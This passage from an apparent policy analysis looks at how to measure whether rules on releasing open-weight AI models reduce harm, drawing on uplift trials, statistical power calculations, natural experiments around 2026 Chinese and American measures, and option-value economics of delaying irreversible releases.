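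In surveys, people can't report images they don't know about, and victims can rarely name the model used. Surveys are therefore useful mainly for estimating the total amount of harm, while police files and cloud records are better sources on the tools. Survey questions about sexual abuse can also distress respondents, and children need particular protection.

### What a randomised trial can add

Researchers can test whether AI helps people do something dangerous without waiting for incidents. In a randomised uplift trial, they randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the AI. Skill and motivation should then be about equal in the two groups, so the difference between the groups' results is an estimate of the AI's effect.

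The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory took place in summer 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with leading AI models. The participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type used in gene therapy.

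Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

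The researchers then combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could not rule out an important effect on completing them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12%, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group.

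*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a separate experiment with novices, found a much larger effect on problems that people solve at a computer, where access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their results has no single explanation, but it is a good reason not to treat help with written problems as evidence of help in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues' participants got useful instructions for growing cells but often received incorrect genetic sequences and materials for another task.

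Neither result directly measures the marginal risk of open weights. The laboratory trial used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. In that respect they resembled an open-weight model without its external safeguards, but the comparison group had no AI. A trial to measure marginal risk would need at least three groups, with one using only the internet, one using a closed model with its normal safeguards, and one using a modified open-weight model. The difference between the last two would estimate how much the open model added for people who could already use the closed one. The trial would also need current models, since those in the 2025 trial are more than a year old.

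Even then, the trial would measure ability rather than incidents, because the researchers recruit the participants, set the goal and provide the laboratory. Outside the trial, someone has to want to cause harm, obtain the materials and avoid being caught.

Suppose ten people a year would succeed at some dangerous task without AI. If the trial's estimate applied to them, about 14 would succeed with AI, with an interval of 7 to 26. Estimating how many people try requires police, intelligence and cloud records, and for biological misuse the number may be too small for those records to show a trend.

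## Why no study has isolated the effect of a rule, and which designs could

An evaluator with perfect records would know how much harm occurred under a rule, but not how much would have occurred without it. That counterfactual is hard to estimate for most laws, and especially hard for rules on open weights.

### Why the counterfactual is hard to estimate

Most of the rules are too new to have produced much data. The European Commission gained its power to fine developers in August 2026, so there won't be a full year of data under enforcement until August 2027. China's registration duty is even newer. The Biden administration's export rule could have produced earlier data, but the government withdrew it before companies had to comply, and it exempted open weights anyway.

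Weights also cross borders, which undermines the usual comparison between a country with a rule and a country without one. If a European rule persuades a Chinese company to withhold a model, Americans lose it too. Any fall in harm would then appear in both places, and the comparison would show no difference. It would also show almost none if the company published the model everywhere except Europe and Europeans downloaded it from a mirror. An evaluator therefore couldn't tell whether the rule had reduced harm in both places or in neither. Controls that affect people in only one country are easier to study. British courts' blocks on piracy sites, for example, changed what British customers could reach but didn't affect access elsewhere.

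Developers may act before a rule takes effect. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) cites a post by an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which said officials had been working on the October draft since the first half of the year and had consulted companies. If a company changed its plans in May, an evaluator who dated the rule's effect from October would count that change as part of the period before the rule and underestimate the effect. Hurried releases cause the opposite error. Suppose a country's developers normally publish 10 models a month, but release two models a month early to beat a deadline. The count falls by a third, from 12 in the last month before the rule to 8 in the first month under it, even though the rule prevented no releases.

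Harm could rise even under a useful rule, simply because the available models had improved. The newsletter Import AI (2026) notes that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight models and the leading models shrank between 2025 and 2026, so misusers had a shorter wait for the same abilities. Comparing harm in those two years would mix this change with the effect of the rule. A single popular tool, such as ARTEX, could also change the number of attacks more than the rule did.

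### How much data a study needs

Even without these problems, chance would hide a small effect. In the earlier example, a restriction on one release prevented 9% of incidents, which would reduce 100 a month to 91. Researchers commonly ask two things of a study that looks for such a fall. If the rule had no effect, the study should wrongly report one no more than 5% of the time (a 5% test). If the fall is real, the study should detect it at least 80% of the time (80% power). Assuming that incidents are independent of one another and there is no underlying trend, the number of months needed on each side of the rule is roughly:

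*n = 7.85 × (λ₀ + λ₁) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁)²*

*λ₀* and *λ₁* are the average numbers of incidents a month before and after the rule. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, the values from the normal distribution that correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. If incidents fall from 100 to 91 a month, *n* is 7.85 × 191 ÷ 81, or about 18 months on each side of the rule.

But the effect in that example lasts only four months, until someone releases an equivalent model. With four months of data on each side, the study would have about a one in four chance of detecting the fall. Adding years of records from before the rule would raise that chance, but it would stay below one in two. Adding more months after the first four would lower it, because the rule has no effect in those months. Averaged over 18 months, the 36 prevented incidents come to only two a month, and detecting a fall that small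 would take more than 30 years of data on each side.

A rule's effect on rare harms is even harder to measure. If a rule cut some serious kind of attack from four a year to two, an evaluator would need about 12 years of data from before the rule and another 12 from after it to detect the change. No government is likely to leave its AI law unchanged for that long.

The table shows what happens to the 9% example when its assumptions change.

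| Change in incidents | Conditions | Data needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 91 a month | Independent incidents, no trend, complete records | 18 months |
| 100 to 91 a month | Incidents come in clusters that double the random variation | 37 months |
| 100 to 91 a month | Records capture only 30% of incidents | 62 months |
| 100 to 91 a month | The evaluator must also estimate a steady trend | 74 months |
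| 100 to 35 a month | Independent incidents, no trend, complete records | Less than 1 month |
| 4 to 2 a year | Independent incidents, no trend, complete records | 12 years |

Clusters are common. The espionage group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations made one decision to start a campaign, so those attacks provide much less information than 200 unrelated ones. The fall from 100 to 35 matches the earlier case, where the restricted model is one that most misusers would have chosen. An effect that large would be hard to miss in a common type of harm, so a small study that finds no effect is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but almost no evidence against a fall of 9%.

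No published study appears to have applied any of the following designs to a binding rule on open-weight releases, although all of them are standard in other fields.

### One record over time

In an interrupted time series, the evaluator estimates the trend before the rule, projects it forward, and compares the projection with what happened. If monthly reports of some harm had been rising by 3 each month and reached 100 when the rule began, the projection for six months later would be 118. An actual count of 109 would suggest that the rule had prevented 9 incidents that month. The study of police action against booters compared attacks with a projected trend.

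The design needs no comparison country, which suits a product that crosses borders. But any other change at about the same time can look like an effect of the rule. For example, a hotline might introduce an easier reporting form in the same month, or a famous case might prompt more victims to come forward.

The estimated effect of a rule also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If monthly incidents grew by 10% a month, they would rise from 100 to 177 in six months. An evaluator who assumed a rise of 10 a month would expect only 160. If a rule then prevented 17 of the 177 incidents, the evaluator would see the expected 160 and conclude that the rule had done nothing. With a fast-growing technology, it is often unclear which projection is right.

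### Two harms, only one of which depends on open weights

Difference-in-differences adds a second record that the rule should not affect. Since a comparison between countries works poorly for weights, a comparison between harms is more promising. Hotlines receive reports of fake intimate images made with AI and of real private photographs that someone has shared without consent. Publicity about a hotline would probably increase both kinds of report, but nobody needs a model to share a real photograph. Here are some invented monthly figures for a rule on image models:

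| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made images | 200 | 210 | +10 |
| Real photographs | 200 | 240 | +40 |

Taken alone, the AI-made images rose by 10 a month, as if the rule had failed. But if they would otherwise have risen by 40, as the real photographs did, the rule prevented 30 a month:

*effect = (210 − 200) − (240 − 200) = −30*

The calculation is valid only if both kinds of report would have changed by the same amount without the rule. An evaluator can partly check this by seeing whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years. They may not have, since better image models increase the number of fakes but not of real photographs.

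The estimate would also be misleading if offenders switched from one harm to the other. Suppose both kinds of report would have risen to 225 without the rule, but the rule led 15 offenders a month to share real photographs instead of making fakes. The observed figures would be the same as in the table, and the evaluator would again report that the rule had prevented 30 incidents a month. In fact it would have prevented 15 fakes and caused 15 other offences, leaving total harm unchanged. The comparison harm should therefore be one that misusers are unlikely to switch to.

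If the two harms start at different levels, the evaluator must also decide whether to compare absolute or percentage changes. If reports of real photographs had gone from 400 to 480, subtracting that increase of 80 would give an effect of −70, whereas assuming that reports of AI-made images would also have grown by 20% would give −30. An evaluator who decided after seeing the data could pick the more convenient answer. The comparison harm's record also adds random variation, so if the two harms were about equally common, detecting the 9% fall would take about 38 months on each side instead of 18.

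### Models just below a legal threshold

An evaluator can often see developers' reactions sooner than any change in harm. If a law applies to models with at least 2 trillion parameters, as China's draft would, developers may build models slightly smaller than that to avoid it. The evaluator can compare the number of models just below the threshold with the number just above it. For example, if developers released ten models with between 1.8 and 2.2 trillion parameters, and each was equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold, nine or more would fall below it only about 1% of the time.

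According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai all had models near or above 1 trillion parameters in October and could reasonably be expected to cross 2 trillion with their next releases. If those releases cluster at 1.9 trillion, that would suggest the draft influenced them. The flagships released so far are larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November, has 2.4 trillion. This is weak evidence that the draft had no influence, because developers choose a model's size before they train it, and these companies probably chose before they could read the draft.

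A cluster can also form for reasons unrelated to the rule. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters may fit well on a standard set of chips, for example, so the evaluator should check whether developers were already choosing that size before the rule was proposed. Thresholds based on training compute are harder to study, since outsiders usually have to estimate the compute, and their errors make any cluster less distinct.

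This design measures only how a rule affects developers' decisions. If a model with 1.9 trillion parameters is as useful to hackers as one with 2.1 trillion, a cluster of models below the threshold is evidence that developers avoided the rule, but not that the rule reduced harm.

### Access in random order

If a lottery decides who gets something first, the people who get it early and those who wait should otherwise be alike on average. Nobody can run such a lottery for weights among the general public, because one recipient could upload them and end the experiment. But developers can randomise early access through a service they control, and hosts can randomise the order in which they introduce a safeguard.

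For example, Zhipu let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. If it had chosen them by lottery from the organisations that qualified, researchers could have compared how quickly organisations with and without early access fixed their software, which would have helped to measure how much defenders gain from a delay. Such a trial would need about 200 organisations in each group to detect a fall in the share that suffer successful break-ins from 20% to 10%.

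The main danger is that the groups affect each other. If a software company with early access fixes a flaw and sends the update to everyone, the waiting organisations benefit too, and the trial understates the value of early access. Such spillover can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose Hugging Face introduced checks on requests in half of its image-editing Spaces, chosen at random. Some abusive users would move to the unchecked half, so the difference between the halves would be larger than the fall in abuse across the site.

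A lottery also leaves some people without protection for a while, which is easier to justify when the developer or host couldn't have protected everyone at once. These trials randomise access to a service or a safeguard, so they provide evidence about parts of the causal chain, not about the effect of a ban on publishing weights.

### What changed after China's October announcement

On 16 October 2026, China published a draft export catalogue that included new limits on AI hacking tools. Within a month, three leading developers announced models with reduced hacking abilities. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing its weights. Ding and Anderson describe the reductions as following the government's proposal. The timing is consistent with the draft having caused the reductions, but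 other explanations fit at least as well.

Moonshot's change came too quickly to be a simple response to the published text. The company removed hacking-related data from the training material and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It introduced the finished model eight days after the announcement. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the older Kimi K3 with a large amount of further training, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Moonshot therefore probably chose the data before 16 October, though it could have known what was coming because officials had consulted the industry.

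The companies' explanations don't show whether they were responding to official pressure. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Tencent, which filtered out training material on writing exploits and penetration testing, also cited safety risks, according to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Both had reason to worry about AI-driven attacks whether or not the government acted, but a company responding to that pressure might give the same explanation. Z.ai's security reviews of GLM-5.3 came at least a month before the draft, which suggests that some Chinese developers were becoming more cautious anyway.

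Alibaba returned to its usual practice when it withheld the weights of its flagship, Qwen4-Max. The company had kept the largest models in its Qwen series, which it calls Max, closed in 2024 and 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights came out only in August 2026, was the first exception, as The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) notes. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model, claims it beats GPT-6.1-Sol* interprets the return as a commercial strategy in which Alibaba keeps its best model to itself and maintains its open-source platform with smaller ones.

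Moonshot made the opposite choice and released a larger model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November, while the government was still taking comments on the draft. If the draft had deterred developers from publishing models above 2 trillion parameters, we would expect Moonshot to have hesitated too. However, the promise of automatic licences for open-source releases gave it a reason not to hesitate.

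The draft may have accelerated some releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish before the rule is final, because technology already in the public domain is exempt. A ministry spokesperson confirmed the exemption in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. DeepSeek released an updated model, V4.1 Flash 1017, on 17 October, one day after the announcement. It was the most used model on OpenRouter the following week, according to a Chinese testing group cited in Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). To tell whether the release was hurried or planned months before, an evaluator would need the companies' internal schedules, or at least the usual intervals between their versions.

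There is some evidence of what the filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro achieved, but not of what caused Moonshot to filter it. On Moonshot's own hacking test, which nobody has independently verified, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. It still beat its predecessor. Moonshot reports a score of 85.7% on the same test for DeepSeek's October model, which *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists among the new open releases. So on this one test, the filtering kept the highest score for an open model at 85.7% instead of 90.5%, and a hacker who found Kimi inadequate could have used DeepSeek's model instead.

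Several other things happened at about the same time. Brand and Lambert report the American procurement order against DeepSeek in the same week as the draft, and they thought people had overreacted to the draft. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, and that American developers strengthened their defences against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it had fewer chips. If Chinese developers publish fewer or weaker models this winter, the chip shortage could be the reason. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had also recently changed its method, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' rankings, so an apparent fall in quality could partly reflect that change.

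A better study would compare Chinese open-weight developers with American and European ones, using the same independent tests before and after October. If the hacking scores of Chinese models fell relative to their ordinary coding scores, but those of Amazon's and Mistral's models did not, that would be decent evidence of a cause specific to China, though not necessarily the draft. If the scores fell everywhere, general alarm about hacking would be a more likely cause. The comparison would measure the models' abilities, not the harm people do with them.

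### What the June order could reveal

The American order of June 2026 has two advantages over the Chinese draft as a natural experiment (an event that changes people's circumstances almost as an experimenter would). Customers had little warning, and the order was soon reversed. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the directive of 12 June, as Khawam describes, but Fable 5 was back by 1 July. The restrictions had ended by October, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

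The order restricted closed models, so it isn't a test of a rule on open weights. It could show how readily people switch to open models when a closed one disappears. The 22-point fall in Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of OpenRouter's traffic between January and June doesn't measure this, partly because of rising prices and the release of GLM-5.2. If the decline had been steady, the share would have dropped by about three points over the length of the outage anyway. Dawn also reports that, shortly after the order, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for its new GPT-5.6, so OpenAI's customers also had a reason to look elsewhere.

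The combined share could also understate switching. It would not have changed if a developer replaced Fable 5 with one of Google's models or an older Anthropic model. And because OpenRouter measures the amount of text, a few customers running AI agents that process a lot of it on a cheap open model could reduce the closed companies' share even if nobody else switched.

OpenRouter could answer the question better with daily records for each account. Researchers would compare accounts that relied on Fable 5 in May with accounts that had rarely used it, before, during and after the outage. These invented figures show the share of each group's traffic that went to open-weight models:

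| | May | During the outage | Late July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that relied on Fable 5 | 20% | 45% | 30% |
| Other accounts | 40% | 45% | 46% |

If the first group's share rose by 25 points during the outage and the second's by 5, the estimated effect would be 20 points. If the difference then shrank to 4 points by late July, that would suggest that most people who switched had come back. The reversal would make the result more convincing, because the effect of a lasting change, such as the release of GLM-5.2, would not have stopped on 1 July. GLM-5.2 could still have appealed more to people who wanted a replacement for Fable 5 than to everyone else, so the researchers should compare groups that do similar kinds of work.

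Anthropic could not block only foreigners, so it blocked everyone, and American users could not serve as the natural comparison group. The trusted partners that the government exempted after two weeks are a poor substitute, because officials chose them.

The results would apply only partly to misuse. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers doing legitimate work, and a fraudster may care more about weak safeguards than about quality. The outage also pushed people from closed models to open ones, while a rule on releases would push them from a new open model to an older one or to a closed service. Still, the study would provide a rare measurement of substitution from real behaviour, without requiring anyone to restrict another model.

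### A study whose result could count against a rule

A credible study needs a rule that affects a fairly common harm, and researchers have to start collecting data before the rule takes effect. One such rule could let developers publish an image model only if they have removed sexual images from its training data.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Monthly reports of AI-made intimate images of real people, whatever model made them, with a yearly victim survey to estimate unreported cases |
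| Comparison | Monthly reports of real intimate photographs shared without consent |
| Period | The 24 months before officials first consult companies, and the 24 months after the rule takes effect |
| Analysis | Difference-in-differences in percentages, with the method and computer code published before the rule takes effect |

The outcome would include images made with closed services and old models, so that a switch to those tools would not be mistaken for a reduction in harm. The researchers would leave out the months between the consultation and the rule's start, when developers might change their plans or hurry releases. They would also repeat the analysis with false starting dates from earlier years. If effects often appeared at those dates, they could not trust the result for the real one.

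If there were 400 reports of each kind a month and clusters doubled the random variation, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 8%, and its 95% interval would extend about 6 percentage points on either side of the estimate. A similar study of a rare kind of attack would have almost no chance of detecting an effect. People would keep using older image models, so two years might be too short to see the rule's full effect, and the researchers should plan to repeat the analysis later.

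Before seeing any data, the researchers would also have to state the smallest reduction that would justify the rule's costs, say 10%. If the estimate were a 2% fall, the interval would run from an 8% fall to a 4% rise, which would rule out a 10% reduction over those two years and count against the rule. If the estimate were a 5% fall, the interval would run from an 11% fall to a 1% rise, and the researchers would have to report that they still didn't know.

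## Whether to regulate before the effect is known

A study of whether a rule reduces harm needs data from after the rule takes effect. Unless another country has already adopted the rule, legislators have to decide without that data. Much of the dispute over open weights is therefore about whether the burden of proof in the meantime should fall on people who want to restrict releases or people who want to publish the weights.

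### The case for evidence first

A guest essay, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), puts the burden on regulators. It has in its sights, among other things, bills in Congress that would have made it a crime to upload or even download some open models. The argument has four premises:

1. Restrictions are costly. They leave companies and researchers renting AI from a few firms, and they weigh most on open developers, who can't control their models after release and so struggle to comply with licensing or liability rules.
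2. There is little evidence that open models have materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.
3. Other people can limit misuse. Banks can block payments, platforms can remove content, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.
4. Governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only when they have confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure would reduce.

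The essay concludes that governments should permit powerful open models by default.

Technology companies took a similar position in July 2026 in Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They also argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. The signatories include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which have both traced attacks to hackers using DeepSeek's models.

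Commercial interest explains some of this support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models. But the argument could be right even if every signatory stood to profit from it.

The main weakness of the argument for waiting is that it requires evidence almost nobody has been collecting. If 1,000 incidents leave 15 usable records, as in the earlier example, a regulator who acts only on demonstrated harm will miss most of the harm. The first convincing evidence of the risk of a rare catastrophe might be the catastrophe itself. The argument also applies a stricter standard of evidence to the harms a restriction prevents than to the benefits lost through it. A company can add up its compliance spending, but the wider benefits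 lost are about as poorly measured as the harms prevented.

The second premise, that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, is also harder to assume now than when the essay stated it in August 2025. Hackers have since used DeepSeek's models in attacks, although the role of the published weights in those attacks is unclear.

The essay compares AI with groceries, electricity and speech, which governments don't restrict without specific evidence of harm. A supporter of restrictions could instead compare it with medicines or passenger aircraft, whose makers have to show that their products are safe before selling them. Each comparison assumes an answer to who should bear the burden of proof.

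### The case for caution first

Özcan and colleagues put the burden on developers. Their argument also has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. Models are becoming more capable, and people can remove their safeguards cheaply.
3. Officials may discover that a model was dangerous only after someone has misused it.
4. Waiting for clear evidence of harm before acting could therefore be a costly mistake.

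They conclude that developers should release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. They think open release may remain appropriate for most current models. Developers could share a riskier model only with vetted researchers, as UK Biobank does with medical data, or let researchers experiment with it in an isolated environment without receiving the weights. They accept that some future models might never be safe enough for any of these forms of access, which would leave most of the world without them.

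Anthropic's chief executive made a version of this argument for biology in his reply to the companies' letter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he thinks a sufficiently capable model could help people turn viruses into weapons quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case. If so, a government that waited for demonstrated harm would not have time to build them. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it. This is some evidence that the danger is not close, but the trial was small and the models are now old.

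This reasoning can justify refusing any release. If, as David Krueger testified, existing tests can't show that a model is safe, a regulator who insists on proof of safety will never get it. Restrictions also carry risks. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the loss of innovation and liberty under government control is the greater danger. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, predicted that a regulatory agency would create long queues of models awaiting approval, according to Fortune (2026).

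Özcan and colleagues also warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. That is too strong, because how much the absence tells us depends on how likely someone was to notice. Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a model is causing serious harm, and *d* is the chance that they would have heard about such harm within a year. If they hear nothing, the probability that it is causing harm becomes:

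*P = 0.5 × (1 − d) ÷ [0.5 × (1 − d) + 0.5]*

With *d* = 0.9, the probability falls from 50% to about 9%, but with *d* = 0.3 it falls only to 41%. A year with no observed harm is therefore good evidence about large attacks that nobody could miss, but poor evidence about fraud or abuse that victims rarely report. It is also poor evidence about the next model if that model can do things this one can't.

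The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. AI Frontiers accepts that governments could, if necessary, require developers to obtain an outside evaluation before release and document their decision. In *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive denies that the company has ever advocated a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all powerful models, open or closed. Critics suspect him of protecting his business. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the competition researcher Max von Thun says that such safety concerns are often sincere, but that companies like Anthropic are also commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

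If both sides accept testing, they still have to agree on what to do when the result is unclear. People who want evidence first would let the developer publish the weights, while those who want caution first would withhold them until more is known.

### What a delay is worth

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, when governments had to decide whether to develop natural areas that could not be restored afterwards. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that it can be better to postpone an irreversible decision even when going ahead looks worthwhile on average. Delay keeps the choice open, and new information may reveal that going ahead would have been a mistake.

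In an invented example with two periods, releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 in each period. The model has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, in which case it also causes harm of 40 in each period. The expected value of release is 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 per period.

| Decision | Total if harmless | Total if dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, release only if harmless | 10 | 0 | 8 |
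| Wait one period, learn nothing, then release | 10 | −30 | 2 |

Releasing now has a positive expected value, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve it. Waiting and learning the truth is worth twice as much, because the developer never publishes the dangerous model. But if nobody learns anything, waiting only loses the first period's value, and the expected value falls to 2.

The option value of the delay is 8 − 4 = 4. Economists use a similar term, quasi-option value, for the difference between waiting with and without learning, which is 8 − 2 = 6. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two are related. Learning adds 6 and waiting for it subtracts 2, so the net gain is 4.

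A delay is therefore worthwhile only if it produces information, as OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* also stresses. A law that made every developer wait six months, without anyone testing the model or preparing defences, would have the drawbacks of a delay without this benefit.

The information doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a test catches a share *s* of dangerous models and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, and the developer publishes only models that pass. Then:

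*value of waiting = 8 × (1 − f) − 6 × (1 − s)*

Waiting is better than immediate release only if the test catches enough of the dangerous models: more than a third if it never flags a harmless model, and more than 60% if it wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless ones. A regulator who wants to justify a delay should therefore say what test will take place during it and roughly how often that test is right.

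Arrow and Fisher treated irreversibility as reducing the benefits of going ahead, which a decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual, so irreversibility alone is not a reason to refuse a release. If the probability of danger in the example were 0.05, releasing now would be worth 16 and waiting to learn the truth would be worth 9.5. Later economists found exceptions to the rule that irreversibility favours delay, mostly where people can choose how much to do. However, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the rule holds more widely than generally recognised. Publishing weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the original reasoning applies fairly directly.

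Nobody knows the right numbers to put in the table, which is the harder problem. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forests' worth right. The same is probably true of open weights, because changing the probability of danger from 0.2 to 0.05 reversed the decision, and experts disagree by much more than that.

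### When a rival will publish anyway

The example assumes that nobody else releases an equivalent model. Suppose instead that a rival will release one in the second period whatever the first developer decides. The benefit and any harm in that period will then be the same either way. The decision affects only the first period, in which waiting gives up an average gain of 2. Learning whether the model is dangerous doesn't help, because the developer can't use that knowledge to stop the rival.

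If the rival's release is only a possibility, with probability *q*, then:

*gain from waiting = 6 × (1 − q) − 2*

Waiting is the better choice as long as *q* is below two-thirds. A government therefore needs to estimate what other developers will do, as well as test the model itself.

Americans who oppose restrictions often treat *q* as close to 1. Sacks argued that China would not adopt the same constraints as the United States, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. This is a good reason to think an American model of ordinary ability will soon have an equivalent, but a weaker reason to think so of a model with dangerous abilities, now that China has drafted export limits on hacking tools and several Chinese developers have reduced their models' hacking abilities.

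Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Hospitals and software companies that now use Chinese models might switch to them. Safer models would do less to prevent misuse, because a person looking for a model that helps with crime would still choose a less safe one.

A rival's plan to publish isn't always a reason to publish. If the probability of danger were 0.3, the expected value of publishing would be 10 − 12 = −2 per period. Even if a rival were certain to publish in the second period, waiting would avoid an expected loss of 2 in the first. The rival's release removes most of the option value of waiting, but whether to publish in the meantime still depends on whether the release does more good than harm.

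### When only use reveals the danger

Waiting can also fail if a hazard appears only when people use the model. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this dependent learning. Their example is oil off California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. The case for some development is stronger when only development produces the information.

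Both kinds of learning apply to open-weight models. A laboratory can test before release whether a modified copy can break into a simulated network, but it can't find out how many people will try to use the copy against real networks, because that depends on what the public does.

Fisher and Hanemann add that much depends on how much development it takes to get the information. An oil company can drill one exploratory well, but a developer can't test an open release on a tenth of its users, because one public copy of the weights is enough to supply everyone. The closest alternative is to offer the model through a service that the developer can switch off. Offering it to a tenth of the eventual users in the first period is worth 0.2 on average. If this trial reveals the true effect, the two periods together are worth 8.2, more than any decision in the table.

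Such a trial would give the developer only partial evidence. It would not show what people would do with private copies, and some misusers would avoid a service that records their prompts.

OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model, is the best-known attempt to learn about a model's effects by releasing it in stages. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

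The staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers nine months to study the smaller versions, and OpenAI shared the larger ones with selected partners. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility in a survey by Cornell researchers, compared with 6.72 for text from the version released in August. Other partners found that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. So the delay produced information, and the small difference in credibility was a reasonable argument for releasing the full model.

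It is much less clear that the delay prevented harm. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean that the staged release prevented misuse, that a model this weak was of little use to criminals, or that nobody was able to detect the misuse that occurred. No similar model was released all at once for comparison.

In August 2019, two graduate students published a reproduction of OpenAI's full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. So for the last three months that OpenAI withheld its model, people could get something close to it elsewhere. Training a leading model now costs far more, so fewer people could reproduce one today, but several companies could.

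Staging a release by size is also limited, because a small version can reveal a hazard in a larger one only if the hazard already appears in the small one. This did not matter much for GPT-2. But if a small model can't break into a network, that is no evidence that a larger version can't. For abilities like that, it makes more sense to stage access to the full model.

### Collecting evidence before acting

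In a 2024 report, NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, took a position between the two camps. It found too little evidence on marginal risks and benefits either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that the government collect evidence about what open-weight models can do, evaluate it against "thresholds of concern", and act if a model crossed them.

In the two-period example, this means continuing to allow releases while learning from them. It makes sense if each current model adds little risk and what people learn from it applies to later ones. Although a release can't be undone, the policy for the next one can still change. The approach is much less safe if abilities jump between generations, because the first model to cross a threshold might already be public by the time its evaluation is finished. To avoid that, evaluators would have to set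 thresholds in advance and test models before release. NTIA proposed thresholds but did not set them.

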